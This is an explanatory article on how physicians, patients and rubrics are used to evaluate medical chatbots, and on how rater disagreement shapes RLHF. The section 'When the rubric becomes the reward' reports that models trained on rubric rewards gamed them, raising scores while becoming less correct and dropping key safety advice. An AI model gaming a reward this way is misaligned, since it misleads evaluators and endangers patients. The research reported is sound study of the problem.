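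The title's claim that people "over trust" AI depends on how wrong the low-accuracy replies were. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a reply was accurate, and a reply with one "yes" and three "maybes" went into the low-accuracy group. Some of those replies may therefore have been vague rather than false. The four physicians also knew that a machine had written the replies. If this knowledge lowers physicians' ratings, as the same researchers argue, some replies were better than their label. The doctors' replies were often hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. Still, lay participants trusted the replies that physicians doubted only 0.2 points less, which is too small a drop for a developer to rely on as a warning.

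The comparison by Afolabi and colleagues used much better models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers without knowing which model had written each one, but they used different scales. These are some of the averages out of 5:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
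| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The researchers report that physicians clearly separated the models, while lay people rated them all favourably with little separation. This describes the lay ratings of trust well (ChatGPT-5 scored 3.98 and Claude 3.91), but the other lay ratings less well. Lay people separated the models on actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps to take) at least as widely as physicians did on accuracy. They also ranked the three models in the opposite order for ease of understanding. With ChatGPT-5, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to follow.

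Small panels give noisy scores in both groups. The reliability of the panel's average, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten lay people. A standard formula (Spearman-Brown) converts the reliability R of an average over k raters into that of one rater:

single-rater reliability = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician and 0.09 for one lay person. By the same formula, it would take about 21 physicians or 40 lay people for the average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80. Adding more raters of the same kind would not make the lay panel representative, because its members were about 25 years old on average and all were studying for a degree or already had one.

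### When patients and clinicians disagree about empathy

Patients don't simply give higher scores than doctors. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered the messages that Chinese cancer patients had sent to 17 oncologists in 4,257 written consultations. A panel of three oncologists judged both the doctors' and GPT-4's replies, as did 20 patients in cancer treatment, two for each consultation.

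The two panels reached opposite conclusions about empathy. When a patient had asked for help with a treatment decision, the oncologists rated 47% of GPT-4's replies and 30% of the physicians' replies as "great" or "excellent" for empathy. The patients gave those ratings to 17% of GPT-4's replies and 70% of the physicians'. Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists interpreted GPT-4's extra advice and reassurance as empathy, while patients struggled to find the important information in long replies. A developer that asked only clinicians would have concluded that GPT-4's replies were more empathetic.

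Patients' trust, however, was a poor guide to accuracy, because they trusted GPT-4 less where it made fewer errors. The oncologists found errors in 7.6% of its replies to requests for explanation and in 3.1% of its replies about treatment decisions. Patients rated 78% of the explanations at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of the replies about decisions.

They may also have been reacting to GPT-4's lack of background information, which matters. The physicians already knew many of the people who wrote to them, but GPT-4 had only the messages, and patients often left out their history because their doctor had it. Patients found GPT-4's replies about decisions much less complete than the physicians'. Some of the omissions were dangerous. When a woman with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed it to her muscles or joints, whereas an oncologist would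 have considered whether the cancer had spread. A patient might sense that such a reply leaves out her history without knowing why the history matters.

Expertise in communication doesn't remove the disagreement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' and online workers' ratings of 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The online workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. The people who had sought support also rated the replies on nine measures, and on six of these the online workers came closer to their ratings than the experts did. Kumar and colleagues caution that the online workers and the support seekers may both just have been generous. Even so, an expert who finds a reply dismissive and a recipient who feels understood may both be right,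 because the expert is judging whether the reply follows good practice. A developer has to decide whether it wants to measure good practice or the recipient's experience.

### Dividing the work

All the models in these comparisons have been superseded. GPT-3, ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations behind, as are the ChatGPT replies that Ruben and colleagues reused from a 2023 study, and ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 also have successors. The problem is general. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025 and found that 88% had examined some version of ChatGPT. The old error rates are a poor guide to current models. The differences between raters will probably hold for longer, since patients haven't become better at spotting a wrong dose. If anything,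 rarer and subtler errors should make specialists more necessary.

Separate panels are not a new idea. For *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Google had physicians and lay people independently rate answers from its model Med-PaLM 2. The evidence since then supports giving each group different questions:

| Question | Who should answer it | How |
|---|---|---|
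| Is the answer accurate, and could it hurt someone? | Practitioners in the relevant specialty who know the patient's health system | Rate alone, without knowing the source, and mark the faulty passage |
| How urgently should the patient act? | Practitioners who regularly treat such patients | Choose a level of urgency before reading the model's advice |
| Can people understand and use it? | Patients and others who resemble the likely users, including older people and people with little schooling | Explain in their own words what they would do next |
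| Are the tone and the amount of detail acceptable? | The same patients and users | Rate the answer, with the full spread of scores reported |

Asking people what they would do next is better than asking whether an answer is clear, because people can be confident they understood an answer and be wrong. If the man with the tight chest reads answer B and says he will see how he feels tomorrow, the answer has failed, however highly he rates it. But reading a finished answer is easier than getting one from a model, as members of the public had to do in an Oxford trial.

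The developer should treat the physicians' safety score as a threshold that each answer has to pass before its other scores count. Averaging it with lay people's scores can rank a dangerous answer above a safe one. Suppose lay people give answer A, which tells the man to wait for his routine appointment, 5 out of 5 for clarity, warmth and usability, and physicians give it 1 for safety. Its average is 4. If answer B gets 4, 3 and 3 from lay people and 5 for safety from physicians, its average is only 3.75.

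A majority vote can also hide danger. In the diabetic retinopathy study, an answer that two of the five physicians considered unsafe would have counted as safe. If even one specialist marks a passage as dangerous, a second should review it before the developer accepts the answer.

Practitioners and patients will also have to see some answers more than once. If patients misunderstand an accurate answer, the developer will want to simplify it, and the simpler version may lose the warning that made it safe. In answer B, for example, the developer could easily cut the sentence about calling an ambulance if the tightness returns at rest. A physician should therefore check the new wording before anyone uses it to train or approve a model.

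## Turning clinical judgement into a rubric

The physician who checks a simplified version of answer B has to decide what can safely be left out. If she writes her decisions down as a list of criteria, called a rubric, other physicians or a language model can apply them to the next thousand answers. Each criterion in a rubric usually has a weight.

### Writing the criteria

The developer has to define the model's role and what could go wrong in it before anyone writes a criterion, because advising a man with a tight chest carries different risks from drafting his doctor's notes. A narrow role allows more detailed criteria. For this reason, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot safety test from the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk and leaves the rest of mental health for later.

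Physicians then turn each harm into something that a rater can check. "Handles urgency well" leaves each rater to apply their own standard. "Mentions the heart" is easy to check, but an answer could meet it by assuring the man that his heart is fine. "Tells him to see a clinician today" avoids both problems, and it contains only one requirement, which makes grading more reliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which an automated grader had marked a criterion as met and three stronger models had all marked it as unmet. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some.

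In a pilot, several physicians independently apply the draft rubric to the same few dozen answers. If they disagree on whether an answer "conveys urgency", the criterion may be badly worded. If they dislike an answer that scores well, the rubric is missing something. A physician who didn't write the rubric can then adjudicate, deciding whether to keep, reword or drop each disputed criterion, before the authors revise the rubric and test it again. People outside the project can also find gaps. Spring Health set out its plan in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) and then took comments from clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, among others.

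Rubric writers also have to decide how many criteria to include. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, the general health test that OpenAI released in 2025, with a median of 11 per conversation. *ClinConsensus* is itself a Chinese test, with exactly 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. A longer list catches more omissions, but it can also reduce the weight of the criteria that matter most. If all criteria had equal weight, a criterion for advising the patient to see someone today would make up 9% of the score in a list of 11 and 3% in a list of 30.

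### Facts and values

Some criteria are factual. A physician can look up whether an answer recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Other criteria are normative, meaning they express a view about what a good answer should do. "Avoids alarming him unnecessarily" is normative because someone has to decide how much alarm is necessary. "Tells him to see a clinician today" combines an estimate of risk with a judgement about how much risk justifies losing a day's pay.

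*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another and has no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its own criteria automatically from authoritative clinical guidelines. This improves factual criteria, because a critic can trace each one to its source, but it helps less with the weights. A guideline can support same-day assessment for new chest tightness on effort, but it is unlikely to specify how heavily to weigh a missing warning against a confusing explanation.

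Some roles have no settled guideline. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) notes that no universal guidelines yet exist on what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal. Spring Health's team therefore based its standard on research, suicide prevention guidelines written for clinicians, and outside comments. The standard is reasonable, but it reflects choices that clinical expertise alone doesn't settle, so a developer should at least mark which criteria are normative and say who chose them.

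### Overall scores, scales and yes-or-no criteria

The quickest way to rate an answer is to give it a single overall score. A physician who gives 8 out of 10 to answer B can take everything into account, including faults nobody thought to list, but the developer won't know why she took off two points.

Rating scales split the judgement into qualities such as accuracy and empathy, each scored from, say, 1 to 5. The scores show roughly where an answer is weak. However, one physician may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and in the study by Afolabi and colleagues, which used such scales, a single physician's scores were unreliable.

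With met/not-met criteria, the rater answers yes or no to each item. Belli and colleagues found that asking such narrow questions one at a time made clinicians more consistent with each other and with an automated judge. In an earlier version, a language model read the whole rubric and returned only its final ratings, and the team couldn't tell what had led to them. But with a yes-or-no list, a rater who notices a serious fault that isn't on it has nowhere to record it. A free-text box for anything dangerous would solve this with little extra work.

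### How a good average can hide a dangerous dose

The usual way to combine met/not-met criteria is a weighted score:

score = total points for the criteria an answer meets / maximum positive points

Harmful content has negative points, so an answer that "meets" a negative criterion loses them. Scores below 0 usually count as 0. A small rubric for the man with the tight chest might look like this:

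| Criterion | Points | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to see a clinician today | 7 | met | met |
| Tells him to call an ambulance if the tightness returns at rest | 5 | met | not met |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as breathlessness | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains in plain words why tightness on effort matters | 3 | met | met |
| Tells him to take a dangerous dose of his blood pressure tablets | −8 | met | not met |

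The maximum is 20 points. Answer C meets every positive criterion but loses 8 points for telling the patient to take a dangerous dose, so it scores (20 − 8)/20 = 0.60. Answer D contains nothing dangerous but leaves out two useful pieces of information, so it scores 10/20 = 0.50. C ranks higher under the rubric, although few physicians would let a patient see it.

A larger penalty only partly solves the problem. With a 10-point penalty for the dangerous dose, the two answers would tie. With an 11-point penalty, D would score higher than C, but a safe answer that met only the 3-point criterion would still score below C. A veto gives any answer with a dangerous dose a score of 0, whatever else it contains. C's score then falls from 0.60 to 0, below D's unchanged 0.50.

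If a rubric has ten vetoes and a grader wrongly triggers each on 2% of safe answers, about 18% of safe answers would score 0, assuming the mistakes are independent. It therefore makes sense to reserve vetoes for a few errors that no other merit could excuse, and to have a second person check each veto.

Averaging over many answers can hide even a veto. A model that scores 0.80 on 95 answers and 0 on five dangerous ones averages 0.76, the same as a model that scores 0.76 on all 100 and gives no dangerous answers. The developer should therefore publish the number of vetoed answers next to the average.

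### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on requests that clinicians make, such as help with a diagnosis, a referral letter or a literature search. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an outside clinician's review of the test, explains how OpenAI built it. A physician wrote each conversation and its rubric. Another physician reviewed the case for realism and difficulty and the rubric for quality, and a final adjudication resolved ambiguities. Three or more physicians judged every example. In all, 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. Of 15,079 candidate examples, 525 made it into the test, and about a third of those came from physicians who were trying to make the model fail.

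Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so the largest possible penalty would only have brought answer C level with answer D. Answers also lose 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 6 points, which reduces the incentive to mention everything in the hope of meeting more criteria.

OpenAI also asked physicians in the relevant specialty to answer the same requests, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when working inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which has its own medical search.

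The physicians could score 43.7 without being wrong more than half the time, because OpenAI had filled the test with difficult cases and a doctor loses points for leaving out anything a colleague listed. The results by task suggest that omissions mattered. According to OpenMFM, the physicians scored 42.7 on clinical consultations, against 51.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, but 32.1 against 64.1 on writing and documentation. Doctors can presumably write a referral letter that another doctor can use, but it may be shorter than the one the rubric's author had in mind. On difficult cases from ordinary use, as opposed to attempts to make the model fail, the physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians were statistically tied.

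As The Decoder points out, OpenAI built this test and ran its own models on it. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4 as the grader. But because the test is published, others can run it on newer models. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran it in November with the same grader and broke down the scores of ten leading models by the skill each task required. The median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 61.4 for communication and 21.0 for safety and ethics. Some of these categories contain few tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 40-point gap is hard to dismiss, and a hospital that saw only the model's overall score would not know about it.

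The ten models were also relatively poor at asking for missing information. They met a median of 66% of the criteria for this by weight, the lowest median among the eight types of criteria.

### VERA-MH

VERA-MH tests chatbots on whole conversations instead of single answers. A person may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many messages, and a reply that is harmless once can do harm if the chatbot keeps repeating it. A language model therefore plays the user, following one of 100 personas that differ in age, history, isolation and willingness to talk about suicide. Clinicians assigned a high suicide risk to 30 personas, medium to 30, low to 30 and none to 10. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, each of up to 30 turns.

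The rubric covers five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour: whether it detects possible risk, asks directly about it, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation, and stays within the proper limits of an AI. Each relevant aspect receives a rating of best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm. Another language model assigns these ratings by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no.

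Within each aspect, the judge checks for the most serious failures first, such as giving the user information about suicide methods. The first "yes" fixes the rating and ends the questions on that aspect. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if the judge finds none of the listed failures, so warmth can't make up for failing to give a crisis line. The results are a table of 20 percentages with no total score, which makes a dangerous weakness easier to see, although it also makes models harder to rank.

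To check the rubric, Bentley and colleagues had three licensed clinicians, from a pool of six, rate each of 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, far higher than for most clinicians' ratings of model answers. The clinicians had trained on the rubric and practised together, and all worked for Spring Health, so outsiders might agree less.

When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", accounting for 27.5% of disagreements. This is probably because the worst failure sets the rating. If one clinician thinks the chatbot failed to ask about suicide and another thinks a vague question was enough, their ratings may be far apart even if they agree on everything else. A rubric that lets a single failure decide the rating needs especially clear wording about what counts as that failure.

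The simulated users are a weaker part of the test. Clinicians rated the realism of how they communicated at a median of 3 out of 5, and some found them repetitive. When clinicians rated how openly a user had disclosed distress, they matched the level the designers intended only 36.5% of the time. This matters because people who hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise. The study used ten early personas, and the current 100 may be better. VERA-MH is also limited to English, and its personas are mainly American. It assesses only the text of the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't account for any human the company might alert.

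### When the rubric becomes the reward

In training, a rubric score can replace the reward model's score, and this appears to work well in medicine. *Health-SCORE* (2026) found that rubric rewards improved models' results on HealthBench's hardest questions and on a separate medical test. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B graded its own answers to the easier HealthBench questions. After training on those grades, it beat OpenAI's o3 on the hard ones.

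But both experiments measured success with rubrics, and a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics will do well on them whether or not its answers have become safer. If no criterion mentions a particular harm, an answer containing it gets the same reward as one without it, so training does not discourage that harm.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this effect. They trained a small model on about 12,500 medical questions and had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a scale of 1 to 7, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

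The researchers suggest that the cause is what the criteria cover. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. For HealthBench, the figures were 76% and 22.5%. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum itself. Its researchers trained another small model on medical rubrics. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training had not used. Those criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters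 and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the scores changed. They compared the ordinary weighted sum with their own method, ProRubric, which groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure:

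| Change to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the scores by about 1 point, so the needless test and the missing advice made no detectable difference to the weighted sum. A model could score higher by deleting "see someone today" and naming a few heart conditions.

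ProRubric works almost like a veto for each group of criteria. The model scored 36.8 on the physicians' agreed criteria when trained with it and 26.0 when trained without it, and ProRubric also slightly improved its score on the detailed criteria. But 36.8 was well below the model's score of 54.1 before training, because a good result in one group could still make up for a failure in another. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset, with no rubric reward, raised the score to 66.3 but worsened its results on medical exam questions.

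Language models judged the answers in both experiments, and the trained models were far smaller than commercial ones. Large developers also combine rubrics with other kinds of training, which may prevent some of the damage. Still, two teams working with different models found that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected the decline because it kept the criteria physicians had agreed on out of training. Developers may want to train on such criteria because they are so reliable, and *RubricsTree* (2026) both trained and evaluated a model on the part of HealthBench that contains them. A developer that does this needs new criteria for the final test, preferably from physicians who haven't seen the old ones. A rubric score also misses any harm that the criteria don't cover, so the developer should ask some physicians to read the trained model's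 answers without a rubric and mark anything that could hurt someone.

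## What to do when qualified raters disagree

Physicians who look for dangerous answers won't all mark the same ones. Suppose one of three physicians marks an answer that tells a man with a tight chest to wait for his routine appointment. She may have misread the answer, pictured a sicker man than the others did, or been less willing to accept risk. A record that one physician in three objected doesn't show whether someone needs to correct a misreading or decide how much risk is acceptable.

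### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues tried to find out why their three psychiatrists disagreed, with ICCs of only 0.087 to 0.295. The researchers wrote prompts covering ten kinds of risk, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions, and varied how ill the user seemed and how plainly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. After practising with the scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently rated all 360 answers on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. On every scale, 5 was the best score.

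| Factor | ICC | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
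| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Raters disagreed most on topics where mistakes are most dangerous. The average distance between a rating and the panel's mean was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD. For scale, ratings of 4, 4 and 5 are on average 0.44 points from their mean, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.67 points from theirs.

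The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass harmless answers even if they weren't very helpful. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. C stressed that advice that works in one culture may be wrong in another, and that a model has no information about the user's circumstances.

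The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how well an answer explains the model's limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C told the interviewers that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values, which training the raters further would not resolve.

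They may be right about the values, but the scale probably made the conflict look worse. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires the answer to state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer fits neither description. If the researchers had asked about the disclaimer and the recommendation separately, A and C might have given the same two replies and disagreed only about how much the disclaimer matters.

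The harm ratings also match the three outlooks less closely than the paper suggests. The paper takes C's high scores on the harm scales to mean that C saw the most danger, but on the published scales a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. C therefore saw the least danger in the answers, and B, rather than the safety-minded A, saw the most.

A sample of three can show that qualified psychiatrists sometimes disagree this much, and Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof". But it can't show how common such disagreement is, or how many outlooks psychiatry contains. Stanford University (2026) nevertheless refers to "the three clinical frameworks in use today" in its account of the study. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and each rated every answer only once, so the study can't separate a clinical outlook from one person's temperament, or either of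 them from day-to-day variation in that person's ratings.

The result also has less bearing on RLHF than the paper implies. This form of the ICC falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another. In RLHF, however, raters usually compare two answers, and a psychiatrist who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague will still prefer the same one. The psychiatrists in the study did not choose between pairs of answers.

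### 60,896 judgements from HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians in OpenAI's general health test. In each judgement, a physician decided whether one answer met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

The researchers estimated how much of the variation in the met/not-met labels came from each source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, which means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was not explained by either the physician or the criterion.

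That remainder includes real differences between answers as well as noise. Suppose every physician agrees that answer B meets the criterion "tells him to see a clinician today" and that answer A doesn't. The two answers get different labels, although the physicians and the criterion are the same. The statistical model had no separate term for the answer, so this difference is part of the 81.8% even though the physicians agree on it.

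The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in physicians' labels is useful information. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The real physicians disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, meaning that about 36% of the variation is common to both physicians. Nearly 16 points of that come from differences between criteria, and the other 20 or so come from differences between answers that both physicians recognised. After removing the variation due to criteria, about a quarter of what remains is useful information, and the rest is disagreement about particular cases, including careless mistakes.

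The study detected no effect of having physicians judge cases in their own specialty, but it could easily have missed a real benefit, because the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from a set of cases that usually spanned several specialties.

Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. For some of the cases, other physicians had already recorded whether there was uncertainty and why. When the question was ambiguous or lacked context, the raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain (an odds ratio of 2.55). When the question was clear but medical knowledge was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%. This may be because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they don't know what is wrong with the patient.

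If a man mentions climbing and a tight chest but doesn't say whether the effort caused the tightness, one physician may picture angina and another a pulled muscle. A psychiatrist described the same problem to Jafari and colleagues: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Developers can reduce this disagreement by adding the patient's age, medicines and history to test questions. They should also keep some incomplete questions, since real users leave things out, and have physicians judge whether the model asks for the necessary details. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would remain.

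### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The physicians in HealthBench did not agree especially well. Their kappa of 0.36 was only a little better than the psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.27, although the two statistics are not strictly comparable. The studies differ mainly in how much of the disagreement came from individual raters. Psychiatrist A's average rating was more than half a point above Psychiatrist C's, while in HealthBench the physician's identity explained almost none of the disagreement.

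The rating format probably accounts for part of this, since a yes-or-no question leaves less room for personal strictness than a five-point scale does. The 2.4% also measures only general strictness, so a physician who is hard on emergency advice and easy on tone would look average. When the researchers allowed each physician's strictness to vary by criterion, this variation appears to have accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of all the variation. Physicians in HealthBench therefore do have personal leanings, but these concern particular criteria.

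Agreement also depends on the subject. Many questions in general medicine have an answer that a physician can look up, but psychiatrists have no objective test of a good reply to a despairing person. Yet mental health clinicians can agree well on narrow questions. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating on 98.2% of items about the chatbot's clinical judgement, but on only 65.7% of ratings of how severe the user's suicide risk was. The first figure isn't corrected for chance, and it overstates their agreement if most chatbots passed those items. Still, the same clinicians found it much harder to agree on the degree of risk in the same transcripts.

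In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers, with three clinicians for each conversation. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.55, and much of the disagreement was over whether a criterion applied. The clinicians found "partly met" hard to distinguish from the other ratings. Even after two rounds of practice, they disagreed about how actively a chatbot should ask about risk when asking might introduce new worries. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians with a more structured rubric and a common employer reached 0.77. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists ranged from −0.20 to 0.21 on the same statistic, but given the higher agreement in the other two studies, psychiatry alone can't explain such low values.

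The number of raters affects what a study can detect. One rater with an unusual standard supplies a third of the ratings in a panel of three but would hardly change the overall figures in a panel of 186. But Jafari and colleagues had all three psychiatrists rate every answer, which makes consistent personal differences much easier to see. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a large panel of psychiatrists to rate the same answers both on scales and with yes-or-no criteria.

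### Telling noise from a difference of principle

A physician who would rate the same answer differently next month probably isn't applying a firm principle. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, therefore argue that developers should check whether raters agree with themselves. In one public dataset, they found that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person rated two requests that both asked, in different words, for a way to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one the maximum score for harmfulness and the other a 0.

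Such inconsistency doesn't always cancel out. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A safety label can therefore depend on which raters the developer keeps, though this doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right.

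These raters were not recruited as clinicians, and physicians judging medical answers may well be more consistent with their own earlier judgments. No physician in the Jafari or HealthBench studies judged the same item twice, so neither study shows how much more consistent they are. The HealthBench paper cites evidence that pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

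Repeating items won't show whether raters understand a question the same way. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions. Developers can check for this by interviewing raters about what they understood, or by testing statistically whether different groups of raters treat the same items differently.

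A developer can rule out simpler explanations for a dispute over answer A before concluding that the physicians differ in principle. It can show them the answer again a few weeks later, mixed in with others. If they still disagree, it can supply the missing facts about the man, then ask each physician how she interpreted the criterion and how likely she thinks a heart problem is. If two physicians both say 2%, but only one would let him wait, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. More information about his heart might change their estimates but wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

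### What training does with a split

Suppose the developer skips these checks and trains on the votes. Two of three experts prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model learns to predict a two-thirds chance that an expert will choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln((2/3) / (1/3)) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The language model then learns to raise its reward while staying close to the frozen reference copy. If training reaches the optimum, the odds that it writes A rather than B are

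π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

With β = 0.1, the last factor is e^(10 × ln 2) = 2^10 = 1,024. If the reference copy was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes A about 99.9% of the time. A patient would see B in about one in a thousand conversations, even though one in three experts preferred it.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell derive the general form of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the factor in the example becomes 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Narrower splits are exaggerated less. If 51% of experts prefer A, a β of 0.1 gives odds of only about 1.5 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, even that split would lead the model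 to choose the majority's answer every time.

Taking a majority vote before training makes the problem worse. The reward model then learns from this pair as if the experts had unanimously preferred A, and the pair alone would push the gap between the two answers' rewards ever wider. Keeping all three votes limits that gap to ln 2. In practice, a reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once and engineers stop training before it reaches the optimum, so the result is unlikely to be exactly 1,024. Three votes also give a poor estimate of what experts think. If two of three randomly chosen experts prefer A, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who prefer it runs from 9% to 99%.

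Whether this amplification does harm depends on why the experts split. If A is better and the third expert misread it, training has corrected her mistake. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that giving extra weight to the majority can help when the variation is random error. But if the experts reasonably disagree about risk, training has turned a narrow preference into one the model follows almost every time.

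Slocum and colleagues propose preserving the split by dividing the KL penalty into two parts, so that developers can increase the variety of answers without changing how strongly the reference copy influences them. At one setting, with the same starting point, the model would write A twice as often as B. In their experiments with a small general-purpose model, intermediate settings worked best, and quality began to fall when they increased variety too much.

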